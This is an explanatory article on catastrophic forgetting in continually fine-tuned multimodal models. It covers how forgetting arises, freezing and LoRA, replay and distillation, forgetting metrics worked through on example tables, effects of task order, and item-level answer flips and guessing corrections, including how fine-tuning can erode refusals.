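# Catastrophic forgetting in continually fine-tuned multimodal models: how to measure it and what a low forgetting rate shows

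## What is forgotten when a multimodal model is trained further

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network learns something new and abruptly loses much of what it could do before. It matters for multimodal models, which are language models that also take in images, video or sound, because developers seldom build them from scratch. They take a model that already works and train it further on a sequence of tasks or modalities, which is called continual fine-tuning. The model as it was before the first round is the starting model. "Forgetting" on its own means any fall in performance, large or small, on something the model could do before a later round of training.

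Reports on continually fine-tuned multimodal models often give forgetting as a single percentage, and readers can easily mistake a low one for proof that the update did no harm.

### Why new training damages old abilities

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. A training step computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is on some examples, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. The step doesn't take examples from earlier training into account, so it can change a weight even when an old ability depends on that weight staying the same.

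In 1989, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had all of them right, and then trained it on 17 "twos" sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% five trials later, and to zero by fifteen trials. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid loss in networks that modelled how people recognise items they have studied. By contrast, in an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people who learned a second list of word pairs after a first one forgot the first list gradually. Researchers had known that new learning would disturb old learning to some degree, but the size of the disturbance in networks surprised them.

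French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the network's use of a single set of shared weights for every pattern. Sharing lets the network generalise to new inputs, but it also means that no pattern has weights of its own. He represents the full set of weights as one point in a space with a dimension for each weight. Learning the first set of patterns moves the network to a point where it handles those patterns correctly. Learning a second set moves it to another point, where it may no longer handle the first set correctly. The space also has cliffs, where a very small move wrecks earlier learning.

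The same idea can be expressed for each weight as the slope of the loss on the old data multiplied by the slope of the loss on the new data. If the product is positive, a small change to the weight that lowers the new loss also lowers the old loss, and if it is negative, the old loss rises. To a first approximation, the sign of the sum of these products over all the weights determines whether the old loss falls or rises. In the language models studied in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), the product was negative for 50–75% of the weights, and the positive products were generally too small to offset the negative ones.

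The damage can still be concentrated in one group of weights. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different groups of weights in text models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to find which group's changes caused the damage. Most of it came from changes to the output embeddings (the weights that score each candidate for the next word or word fragment) of tokens that were rare in the new data. Both results concern text, so the losses that follow training on images or sound may be located elsewhere.

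Textbooks describe forgetting as a trade-off between stability and plasticity, in which a network that learns new things more freely keeps less of what it already learned. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, dispute that the two always conflict. They trained a tiny language model (2 million parameters) on four tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When they mixed in examples of those tasks that the model itself had generated, the forgetting disappeared. But a 6-million-parameter model that had already trained on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish had no spare capacity, and could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English. The trade-off is therefore real for a model without spare capacity, and otherwise seems to depend on whether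 the training objective includes anything about the old data.

### The parts of a multimodal model

In a multimodal model, it also matters which weights change. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design for vision. An encoder turns an image into a series of vectors, and a projector, usually a small network, maps them into the form that the language model takes as input. The language model, or backbone, processes them together with the vectors for the words of the prompt and produces the answer token by token. Audio models follow the same design with an encoder for waveforms, according to the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025). NVIDIA's model in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) has one encoder and projector for vision and another pair for audio, both feeding a backbone of 30 billion parameters.

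Developers usually freeze some of these parts, leaving their weights unchanged during training, but their choices vary widely. In *The Projector Forgets Too*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) follow what they call the standard paradigm for vision, freezing the encoder and training the projector and a small set of added weights in the backbone. The audio model in *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) has a frozen encoder and backbone, and only its projector is trained. For one stage of the model in the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the audio encoder while keeping the language model frozen, partly to preserve the language model's existing abilities with other inputs.

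Fully freezing the backbone guarantees no forgetting on text-only prompts, because typed text bypasses the encoder and the projector, so the model computes exactly what it did before. The guarantee does not cover spoken prompts or images, which reach the backbone through parts that were changed or added during further training.

Freezing the whole backbone also limits what the model can learn. Zhu and colleagues trained models on five visual skills and tested them on eight held-out general benchmarks. Tuning the whole language model raised scores on the new skills by 31.8 points and lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 23.3. Tuning only the vision encoder raised the new skills by 9.6 points and lowered the general benchmarks by 10.8. Tuning only the self-attention projections, the backbone weights that control how the model combines information from different parts of the input, raised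 the new skills by 24.9 points and lowered the general benchmarks by 0.6.

For years, work on continual fine-tuning of vision models concentrated on the backbone. To test whether that was enough, Gao and colleagues trained two vision-language models through a sequence of tasks, saved the parts after each task, and at the end put back one old part at a time. When they restored a task's old backbone additions but kept the newest projector, accuracy still fell short on some tasks, including one with questions about icons, so the shortfall had to come from the projector. In an experiment in *CART* (2026), retraining the language model to fit the final projector, which was held fixed, largely restored performance. This points to a mismatch between the two parts, which can cause failure even when each part still works.

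### LoRA, replay and distillation

The "small set of added weights" is usually LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. In place of changing a large weight matrix W, the developer freezes it and adds a correction made of two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x the layer then outputs

Wx + (α/r)·BAx

where r, the rank, is the narrow dimension that A and B share, and α sets the strength of the correction. *AuRA* (2026) describes the path: A squeezes the input down to r numbers, and B expands them again. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the developer trains about 65,000 numbers and leaves 16.8 million alone.

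Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer for general readers, likens LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook. The comparison is right about storage, since removing the LoRA weights restores the original model. But while those weights are in use, they affect every output, so the model can still forget. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning in a 205-million-parameter model trained further on mathematics. Earlier work by Biderman and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, had found that LoRA reduces both learning and forgetting. A developer's use of LoRA is therefore not by itself evidence that the model forgot little.

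Replay means mixing examples of earlier tasks or behaviour into later training. In the final training stage of the speech system in *NAVER LABS System Re-implementation for the IWSLT 2026 Instruction-Following Task* (2026), a paired batch of text-only tasks follows each batch of speech translation or spoken questions to prevent forgetting. If the old data is secret or gone, the model can sometimes supply a substitute, as in the experiment with the four tasks on digits.

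Distillation trains a model to match the outputs of another model, here usually the starting model. It penalizes the model being trained more heavily the further its next-token probabilities are from the other model's. Zhu and colleagues test a version that compares outputs on the new task's data and uses a copy of the model from just before the current stage as the reference. Marek and colleagues compare outputs on replayed text. When they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, ordinary training on a stand-in for the model's original data caused more forgetting than no replay. Matching the starting model's outputs on the same stand-in data almost eliminated forgetting.

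Replay and distillation directly affect a model's behavior only on the inputs they are run on. A replay set of old captioning and chart-reading examples contains no harmful requests, so it does not directly train the model to keep refusing them.

### Tasks in turn, modalities in turn, and single runs

Papers use the word "forgetting" for three training situations, and the numbers from one do not carry over to another.

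In the first, the model learns several tasks in one modality. Gao and colleagues do this, as do Zhu and colleagues, whose five skills are identifying birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text in images and telling the time from clocks. Each task has a score from when the model learned it, so later scores can be compared with that baseline.

Developers of "omni" models add whole modalities in turn. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano Omni in seven supervised stages. The first trained the vision projector, and the second also trained the vision encoder and the backbone. The next two trained the audio projector and audio encoder with the backbone frozen, so they could not affect the model's text or vision abilities. Forgetting became a risk again in the fifth stage, which trained every weight on a mix of data from all modalities. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniVinci*, trained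 vision and audio skills separately on top of a text model and then trained them jointly, reusing some of the earlier vision-only and audio-only data, which amounts to replay. Adding modalities in sequence puts all of a model's abilities in an earlier modality at risk, for example everything it could do with images before it learned to process sound. A handful of task scores measures only a small part of those abilities.

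Most users who adapt a general model instead fine-tune it once, on one task. *Model-Dowser* (2026) treats the resulting loss as a fundamentally different form of forgetting, because the original training data is often unknown and the loss affects the model's general competence. A single run has no earlier fine-tuning task to retest, so forgetting has to be measured with tests outside the training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) train on one target task and report the average fall in accuracy on a set of others. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded when its own attempts are correct.

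### What there is to lose

Forgetting is easiest to see on the tasks in the training sequence, because each has its own test set.

Forgetting is harder to measure for the general abilities the starting model already had, because nobody has a full list of them. NVIDIA compared its finished omni model with the original text backbone on eight text benchmarks. Scores fell from 78.3 to 77.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 89.1 to 82.1 on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. On a test of following instructions, the score rose from 71.5 to 74.2. A reader who saw only the MMLU-Pro scores would conclude that the model's text skills had barely changed.

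Safety behaviour is how a model responds to harmful and harmless requests. It should refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. Developers add this behaviour after the bulk of pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text of every sort. They do this through instruction training and preference training. Instruction training uses example requests with suitable replies, including some refusals, and preference training rewards the kind of answer that people or a scoring rule prefer. In a multimodal model, much of this training is done on text, often before the backbone has processed any images or sound.

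Safety data can be a small part of the training mixture. In the fifth stage of NVIDIA's recipe, which trained the whole model, the mixture held 14,000 text safety samples and 9,000 image safety samples out of 30.5 million, each about 0.02% of the tokens. It had no separate entry for audio safety. The next stage added 45,000 safety samples, and later reinforcement learning aimed partly at safety for text, images and video. The recipe's preference stage rewarded correct answers to visual questions, so the label "preference training" doesn't by itself show that a stage trained safety. These figures don't prove that the model is unsafe with speech. It scored 100 on the harmful-request part of VoiceBench, a test with spoken prompts, so refusal carried over to speech for at least that set of requests.

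There is still reason to expect that further training will make a model less likely to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that training a model to count made it more likely to include numbers in ordinary captions. In a typical fine-tuning set, every question receives an answer, so training on it could similarly teach a model to answer questions it should refuse. Several later experiments bear on whether this happens. Chen and colleagues considered the risk serious enough to include two safety test sets among their non-target tasks, but they averaged the results with those for mathematics and general knowledge, so their headline figure for forgetting does not isolate changes in refusal.

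Suppose a developer trains a vision-language model on six tasks in turn and reports 2% forgetting. That figure could come from scores on the six tasks, from an average over general benchmarks, or from an average that also includes a few safety tests, since all three are called "forgetting". How much can a reader infer from the 2% about the six tasks, the starting model's other abilities, and whether the model still refuses what it used to refuse?

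## Computing a forgetting score from a table of results

Researchers compute forgetting from a table of test scores. The same table can give several figures, because papers differ in which earlier scores are compared with the final ones and in how the losses are averaged. In the three-task example below, forgetting is 1.7, 2.5 or 3.2 depending on the formula. A reader who sees only "2%" therefore can't tell what happened even on the tasks in the sequence.

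### Filling in the table

Before training, the developer fixes the starting model, the order of the tasks and a test set for each task. The test questions must stay out of the training data. The prompts and scoring rules must stay the same throughout, since changing either can change a score even when the model's abilities have not changed. The developer then trains the model on each task in order, testing it on every task after each round of training. In the table of results, the entry R(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i.

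Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out this layout for image classifiers. They test all T tasks after each stage, including tasks the model has not trained on yet, and print the scores from before training as an extra row at the top. For a multimodal model, the top row holds the starting model's scores. Here is a table with invented scores, given as the percentage of questions answered correctly:

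| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| After stage 1 | 80 | 59 | 46 |
| After stage 2 | 60 | 70 | 47 |
| After stage 3 | 76 | 69 | 90 |

Each column shows one task's score over time. The score on task 1 rises from 50 to 80 when the model trains on it, falls to 60 during stage 2 and recovers to 76 during stage 3. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 reach scores of 80, 70 and 90 in their own stages.

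### The formulas

The average final score is the mean of the bottom row:

(1/T) · Σ R(T,j), for j = 1 to T

In the example, the average is (76 + 69 + 90)/3 = 78.3. It depends on both how much the model learned and how much it kept, so the average alone can't serve as a forgetting score.

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score right after its own stage:

(1/(T−1)) · Σ (R(T,j) − R(j,j)), for j = 1 to T−1

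The average leaves out the last task because no training followed it. Task 1 changed by −4 and task 2 by −1, so backward transfer is −2.5. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks. For measures where lower is better, such as word error rate in speech recognition, the signs reverse.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on tasks still to come:

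(1/(T−1)) · Σ (R(j−1,j) − b(j)), for j = 2 to T

Here b(j) is a baseline score on task j. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the accuracy of a network with random weights. That baseline makes little sense for a multimodal model that can already do many tasks. *CRAM* (2026), which adapts multimodal models to a sequence of instruction tasks, instead uses the model's score before any training on the sequence. With this baseline, the example gives (59 − 55 + 47 − 45)/2 = 3.

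The forgetting measure comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. It starts from the best score a task had at any stage before the last:

(1/(T−1)) · Σ (best earlier R(i,j) − R(T,j)), for j = 1 to T−1

Task 1's best earlier score is 80 and task 2's is 70, so the forgetting measure is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 points, the same size as backward transfer with the opposite sign. The two measures differ in size when a task keeps improving after its own stage. If task 1 had scored 80, 84 and 76, it would have lost 8 points from its peak and the forgetting measure would be 4.5, while backward transfer would still be −2.5. Chaudhry and colleagues use a similar case to argue for measuring from the peak. A task that scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages has lost 0.3 by their measure but only 0.2 by backward transfer, which leaves out the improvement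 to 0.8.

The same metric name can refer to different formulas. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) cites Chaudhry and colleagues for "average forgetting" but uses a different formula. It subtracts the final score on a task from the score right after training on that task, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed.

Relative forgetting divides each loss by the earlier score:

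(1/(T−1)) · Σ (R(j,j) − R(T,j))/R(j,j), for j = 1 to T−1

Task 1 lost 4 of its 80 points (5%) and task 2 lost 1 of its 70 (1.4%), an average of 3.2%. Dividing by the earlier score can change which task appears to show more forgetting. In *MLLM-CTBench*, Guo, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on seven tasks in turn, from mathematics to questions about artworks. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fell from 92.1 to 84.5 in economics and from 45.8 to 39.5 in reading text from images. Its score fell by more points in economics, but by a larger share in reading text (14% against 8%).

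The score also depends on the divisor. If the developer divides the total loss of 5 points by all three tasks instead of the two that could have been forgotten, the score in the example is 1.7. Guo and colleagues define backward transfer with the smaller divisor, but the −15.37 they report for LLaVA-1.5-7B, another vision-language model, equals the sum of six task changes divided by seven. Dividing by six gives −17.9.

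All these averages let gains cancel losses. Suppose task 2 ends at 74 instead of 69. Task 2 has then gained 4 points and task 1 has lost 4, so backward transfer and the forgetting measure are both 0, even though the model has become worse at task 1. Software that takes the best score over all stages, including the last, would count task 2's gain as zero and report 2 points of forgetting. Gains and losses on different questions within a single test can cancel in the same way.

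### Which earlier score to compare with

The right reference score depends on what the reader wants to know. Using the score right after a task's own stage shows how much damage the later stages did. Using the best earlier score shows the loss from the peak, but chance variation inflates that loss a little, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Using the starting model's score shows the net effect of the whole sequence.

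The choice can turn a loss into a gain. In the example, every task ends well above the starting model, so by that reference the model forgot nothing. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B from Guo and colleagues show the same effect on some tasks and the opposite on others:

| Task | Starting model | After own stage | After all seven stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about art | 6.0 | 30.4 | 13.4 |
| Visual mathematics | 43.3 | 55.4 | 35.2 |
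| Economics | 35.8 | 67.1 | 29.8 |
| Medical images | 23.6 | 30.9 | 28.1 |
| Reading text in images | 16.6 | 19.4 | 16.8 |

The model lost 17 points on art after the art training stage but still ended 7 points above the starting model. It ended 8 points below the starting model in visual mathematics and 6 points below in economics, even though the sequence included training on both. Backward transfer is strongly negative in all three subjects, so it doesn't show whether the model ended above or below its starting score. The gains may look larger than they are, since a starting model can score low partly because it doesn't answer in the expected format.

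If no stage trains an ability, the developer has to add a column for it to the table, and the natural reference is the starting model's score. Suppose the model in the example could also caption photographs, scoring 82 before the sequence and 74 after it. A forgetting score computed from the three task columns would still be 2.5, because it leaves out the 8 points lost in captioning.

He, Guo and colleagues (2023) added such a column in *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models*. They started one sequence from InstructBLIP, a vision-language model that had already learned to follow instructions on many tasks. They treated those tasks together as "task 0" and measured how much the model forgot them during later stages. They started another sequence from BLIP2, which had learned to connect images with text but had no instruction training, and found more severe forgetting. But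 the two sequences used partly different datasets, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference. A method's forgetting score may change with the starting model or the sequence.

Refusal is another ability that an ordinary task sequence doesn't train. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure the safety of fine-tuned text models against the starting model. When they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples, the share of harmful test requests it fulfilled rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, about six times as high. The share it did not fulfil fell from 97.9% to 87.3%, a relative loss of only 11%. Because the relative change depends so heavily on which share is used, it means little unless the report also gives the rates before and after fine-tuning.

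### Low forgetting because little was learned

A forgetting score can look good because training had little effect in the first place. If the result on task 1 had risen only from 50 to 52 while the model trained on it, and later fallen back to 50, the measured forgetting would be only 2 points.

As an extreme case, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate small network for each of 20 tasks, each of which involved recognising handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Later training could not change the earlier networks, so backward transfer was zero by design. Yet average accuracy was only 0.56 after one pass through the data and 0.67 after five. Their own method, which stores old examples and adjusts any update that would raise the loss on them, reached 0.86 to 0.89. After five passes its backward transfer was −0.02, slightly worse than that of the separate networks, despite its much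 higher accuracy.

To measure failure to learn, Chaudhry and colleagues introduced intransigence. For task k it is

a*(k) − R(k,k)

where a*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model that trains on the data of all tasks up to k together. High intransigence means that the model learned the new task much less well than it could have.

In one experiment, networks were trained on handwritten digits, two new digits at a time, and then tested on telling all ten apart. A method that penalises changes to important weights had a forgetting measure of 0.08, but its intransigence was 0.77 and its final accuracy 55.8%. When the method also kept ten examples of each earlier digit, forgetting rose to 0.14, but intransigence fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 79.7%. Choosing between the two models by forgetting alone would have meant picking the one with accuracy 23.9 percentage points lower.

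Few papers report intransigence, and the reference model can be expensive to train. A reader can still recover how well the model learned from two common figures, because the average score that the tasks reached in their own stages equals

average final score − ((T−1)/T) · backward transfer

In the three-task example this gives 78.3 + (2/3) · 2.5 = 80, which is the mean of 80, 70 and 90. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single network on the rotated digits without any protection against forgetting. One pass through each task gave a final average accuracy of 0.53 and backward transfer of −0.08, while five passes gave 0.43 and −0.40. By the formula, average accuracy just after learning each task was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five, so the network forgot far less with one pass but had also learned far less.

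The same check helps with the claim that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues supported with single training runs. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Guo and colleagues found backward transfer of −6.3 with supervised fine-tuning and −1.9 with reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning had the lower average final score, 46.8 compared with 55.9. Since these averages divide by all seven tasks, adding the losses back shows that the model had reached about 62 with supervised fine-tuning and about 49 with reinforcement learning. On questions about art, supervised fine-tuning reached 28 and then lost 19 points, while reinforcement learning reached 13 and lost less than 1. Reinforcement learning therefore finished 3 points ahead on art, so its retention had some value there.

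Their reinforcement learning included a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model. Removing the penalty increased both learning and forgetting. The average score on each task right after training on it rose to about 60, and backward transfer worsened to −10.7. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports catastrophic forgetting under reinforcement learning, on a newer set of multimodal reasoning tasks, so developers can't rely on reinforcement learning alone to prevent forgetting.

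Low forgetting is more convincing when a paper also gives the scores from right after each training stage. *CRAM* reports these scores for a constraint that keeps new weight updates from overlapping with the directions of earlier ones. The constraint cut average forgetting from 6.73 to 1.35 and lowered accuracy right after training by only 0.75 points, so reduced learning can explain only a small part of the drop in forgetting.

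### Temporary falls during training

In the three-task example, the score on task 1 fell by 20 points during stage 2 and then rose by 16 during stage 3. Neither backward transfer nor the forgetting measure includes this fall, although it would have affected anyone using the model after stage 2. The results table does include the score of 60 after stage 2, but a table with one row per stage would not show a fall that begins and ends within a single stage.

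De Lange and colleagues looked for such falls by testing image classifiers after every training step. Although the networks replayed stored examples, their accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply as soon as a new task began, then partly recovered. The researchers called this the stability gap. In one experiment, a network learned 100 classes of pictures in 20 tasks. Its average final accuracy was 32.9%, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task, measured after that task's own stage, averaged only 0.5%.

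They explain the drop by the balance between two gradients, the directions in which the old and new examples push the weights. When a new task starts, the network already fits the stored examples well, so their gradient is close to zero and barely opposes the new task's large gradient. The weights move, performance on the old examples gets worse, their gradient grows, and the network learns them again. Replay therefore works partly by relearning, and the drop remained even when the researchers stored every earlier example. Distillation has a similar weakness, because at the first step the model is identical to the copy it should match and there is no difference to penalise. Methods that reserve separate, fixed weights for each task avoid the problem, because later training doesn't change those weights.

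De Lange and colleagues propose three measures of the worst case:

- Minimum accuracy averages, over the earlier tasks, the lowest score each one had after its own stage. In the example the lowest scores are 60 and 69, which gives 64.5.
- Worst-case accuracy combines this with the current task's score, giving each task equal weight: (1/3) · 90 + (2/3) · 64.5 = 73. The average final score, 78.3, can never be lower than this when both use the same tests.
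- Windowed forgetting finds the largest drop within a set number of consecutive tests, such as 10 or 100, and averages it over the tasks. It works even when the training data has no clear division into tasks.

These measures depend heavily on how often the developer tests. On a sequence of handwritten digit tasks, minimum accuracy was 73.0% with a test after every step and 91.3% with a test every 100 steps. Testing on 1,000 questions per task gave nearly the same results as using the full test sets, but testing on 100 gave noisier results. Accuracy drops right after the model switches tasks, so a developer with a limited budget can test more often then and less often later.

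The standard averages can also understate how much harder a sequence has become. When De Lange and colleagues increased the rotation between successive digit tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, average final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

These experiments used small networks, and performance may drop less in large multimodal models. *STABLE* (2026) extends this work to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports that an optimiser designed to limit movement away from the earlier solution improves retention with LoRA. A temporary drop may do no harm if the developer releases only the final model, but it matters if people use the model while training continues or if the developer releases versions between stages.

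### How task order changes the score

Task order can change the forgetting score. Guo and colleagues ran their seven tasks in the original order and in reverse. In the original order, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 17.0 points on questions about art after learning five more tasks. In the reverse order, it lost 24.4 points, from 27.2 to 2.8, after learning only one more task, a set of mathematics problems without images. A single unsuitable task can therefore make a model forget one it learned near the end of a sequence.

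The average concealed most of this, because it can stay nearly the same across two orders even when the results for individual tasks differ. Backward transfer, recomputed from the individual task changes with a divisor of six, was −17.9 in the original order and −17.3 in the reverse order (Guo and colleagues print −15.4 and −16.6).

Sometimes the average also changes with task order. *Bisecle* (2025) gives results for eight video tasks in four orders. Average forgetting ranged from 5.55 to 12.85 with LLaMA-Adapter, an existing fine-tuning method, and from 2.87 to 8.93 with the paper's proposed method. The proposed method forgot less in two of the orders and more in the other two, so a comparison on a single order could have favoured either method. In *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026), the forgetting of the standard text models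 also varied substantially when the order of three datasets changed.

Similarity between tasks accounts for part of the effect. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) describes an experiment with two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones, in which forgetting increased as the similar tasks moved further apart in the sequence. A developer could in principle use such results to pick a favourable order, but *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) points out that this requires data from all the tasks in advance, which a developer who adds tasks as needed doesn't have.

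Six tasks have 720 possible orders, so researchers can test only a few. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) uses the default order, its reverse and three random ones, and gives the mean and standard deviation for the random orders. Researchers need to test several orders to claim that a method forgets little in general, but a developer reporting on one finished model needs only the order in which that model was trained.

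## Losses hidden by averages, guessing and small test sets

Suppose a vision-language model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly before an update and 690 after it. The results table shows a fall of 1.0 point. The model may have lost ten correct answers and gained none, or it may have lost 50 and gained 40 on other questions. In the second case, 5% of the questions went from right to wrong. That share is item-level forgetting, and the 1.0 point is net forgetting:

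net forgetting = item-level forgetting − item-level gains

Item-level forgetting is therefore at least as large as the net loss. To compute item-level forgetting, the developer has to save the mark for every question, not just the total.

Which figure matters more depends on the test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that learning one fact, such as the name of a US president, doesn't make up for forgetting another. Questions that all test one skill, such as counting objects in a picture, are closer to interchangeable, so the net change is more informative for them.

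### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Compressed models show this turnover. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied mainly quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Across six quantization schemes and seven standard tests, accuracy changed by 0–2%, but up to 13.6% of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the mildest scheme left nearly all answers unchanged.

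Gains come surprisingly close to losses, given that on a four-option question any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer has only about a one-in-three chance of making it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. On MMLU, the margin of Llama-2-70B chat averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 65% accuracy would get 3.3% of all questions newly wrong and change its wrong answers on another 4.6%. If between a third and a half of those changed wrong answers became correct, accuracy would fall by only 1 to 2 points.

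To find out whether flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 score the models' replies in 80 short conversations. Llama-2-70B chat scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression and 6.80 to 7.23 afterwards, depending on the scheme. But one scheme raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 0.35, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring. Noise of that size could also account for part of the larger model's fall. They describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed.

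Answers that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right both count against a compressed model, because it is supposed to copy the original. But a fine-tuned model is supposed to improve at something, so developers should report its losses and gains separately.

Dutta and colleagues also measured KL divergence, or how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's. Ranking the compressed models by this measure on MMLU gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips (a rank correlation of 0.98). But *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the same divergence corresponds to fewer changed decisions on a set of mathematics problems than on ordinary text, so a low divergence can't replace a count of lost answers.

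Some answers change even without an update. If a model samples its answers and has an 80% chance of getting each question right, then between two runs of the same model 16% of the questions will go from right to wrong and another 16% from wrong to right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from one model, so the true change is known to be zero. Blagojevich and Sunderland, cited in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), count only the changed answers beyond those caused by changing the software engine, restarting it or grouping the inputs differently. A developer can get a similar baseline by testing the starting model twice.

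### Correcting for lucky guesses

Multiple-choice tests add another kind of false loss. A model may guess correctly before an update and incorrectly after it without having forgotten anything.

Harmon and colleagues correct for this with a simple model of guessing. On each question with k options, the model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. Wrong guesses then make up (k−1)/k of all guesses. If accuracy is a, the share of questions that the model got right by luck is

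(1 − a)/(k − 1)

If a model scores 70% on four-option questions, it got 10% of the questions right by guessing and 60% without guessing. Forgetting can affect at most that 60%, because correct guesses don't reflect knowledge that could be lost.

To estimate how many losses luck alone would produce, Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky answers before the update by the share of wrong answers after it:

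chance forgetting = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from item-level forgetting and set any negative result to zero. In the example with 1,000 questions, chance forgetting is 0.10 × 0.31, or 3.1%, which reduces item-level forgetting from 5.0% to 1.9%. Chance gains are also 3.1%, so gains fall from 4.0% to 0.9% and the net change is still 1.0 point. In the paper's own example, a drop from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, they correct the forgetting from 10% to "about 6%", but the formula gives 8%.

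The correction assumes that guesses are uniformly random and that guesses before and after the update are independent, but neither assumption is safe. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses correctly half the time, so it gets more answers right by luck than the formula allows for. A model that always picks the same letter when unsure will repeat its lucky guesses after the update, so none of them will be counted as losses.

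The formula also assumes that the questions the model gets wrong after the update are unrelated to those it guessed on before. If the model instead guesses on the same 400 questions both times, choosing afresh each time, it would get 100 right by luck the first time and lose 75 of those the second time, more than the 50 losses in the example. Luck could therefore explain none, some or all of the losses. Testing the starting model twice gives a more direct estimate of the losses due to luck, at least when the model samples its answers.

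### How much models forget at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues applied the correction to nearly 30 pairs of public text models, each a model before and after further training. They used 12 benchmarks divided into about 100 subjects, let the models reason before answering, and sampled the answers with some randomness. The table gives the ranges of their overall corrected results, as percentages of test questions. They call item-level gains "backward transfer", which elsewhere means the average change in task scores.

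| Further training | Models | Item-level forgetting | Item-level gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction training | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction training | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
| Instruction training | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
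| Reasoning training without earlier instruction training | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training without earlier instruction training | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training after instruction training, little data | Five s1.1 and LIMO models | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training after instruction training, much data | Seven models | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

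Llama 3.1 lost 10.8% of the answers, but its gains exceeded its losses by 0.6 points, so the average showed no forgetting. The balance varied by category. In mathematics the model lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%, while in the category called "culture" it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. That category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about culture in general.

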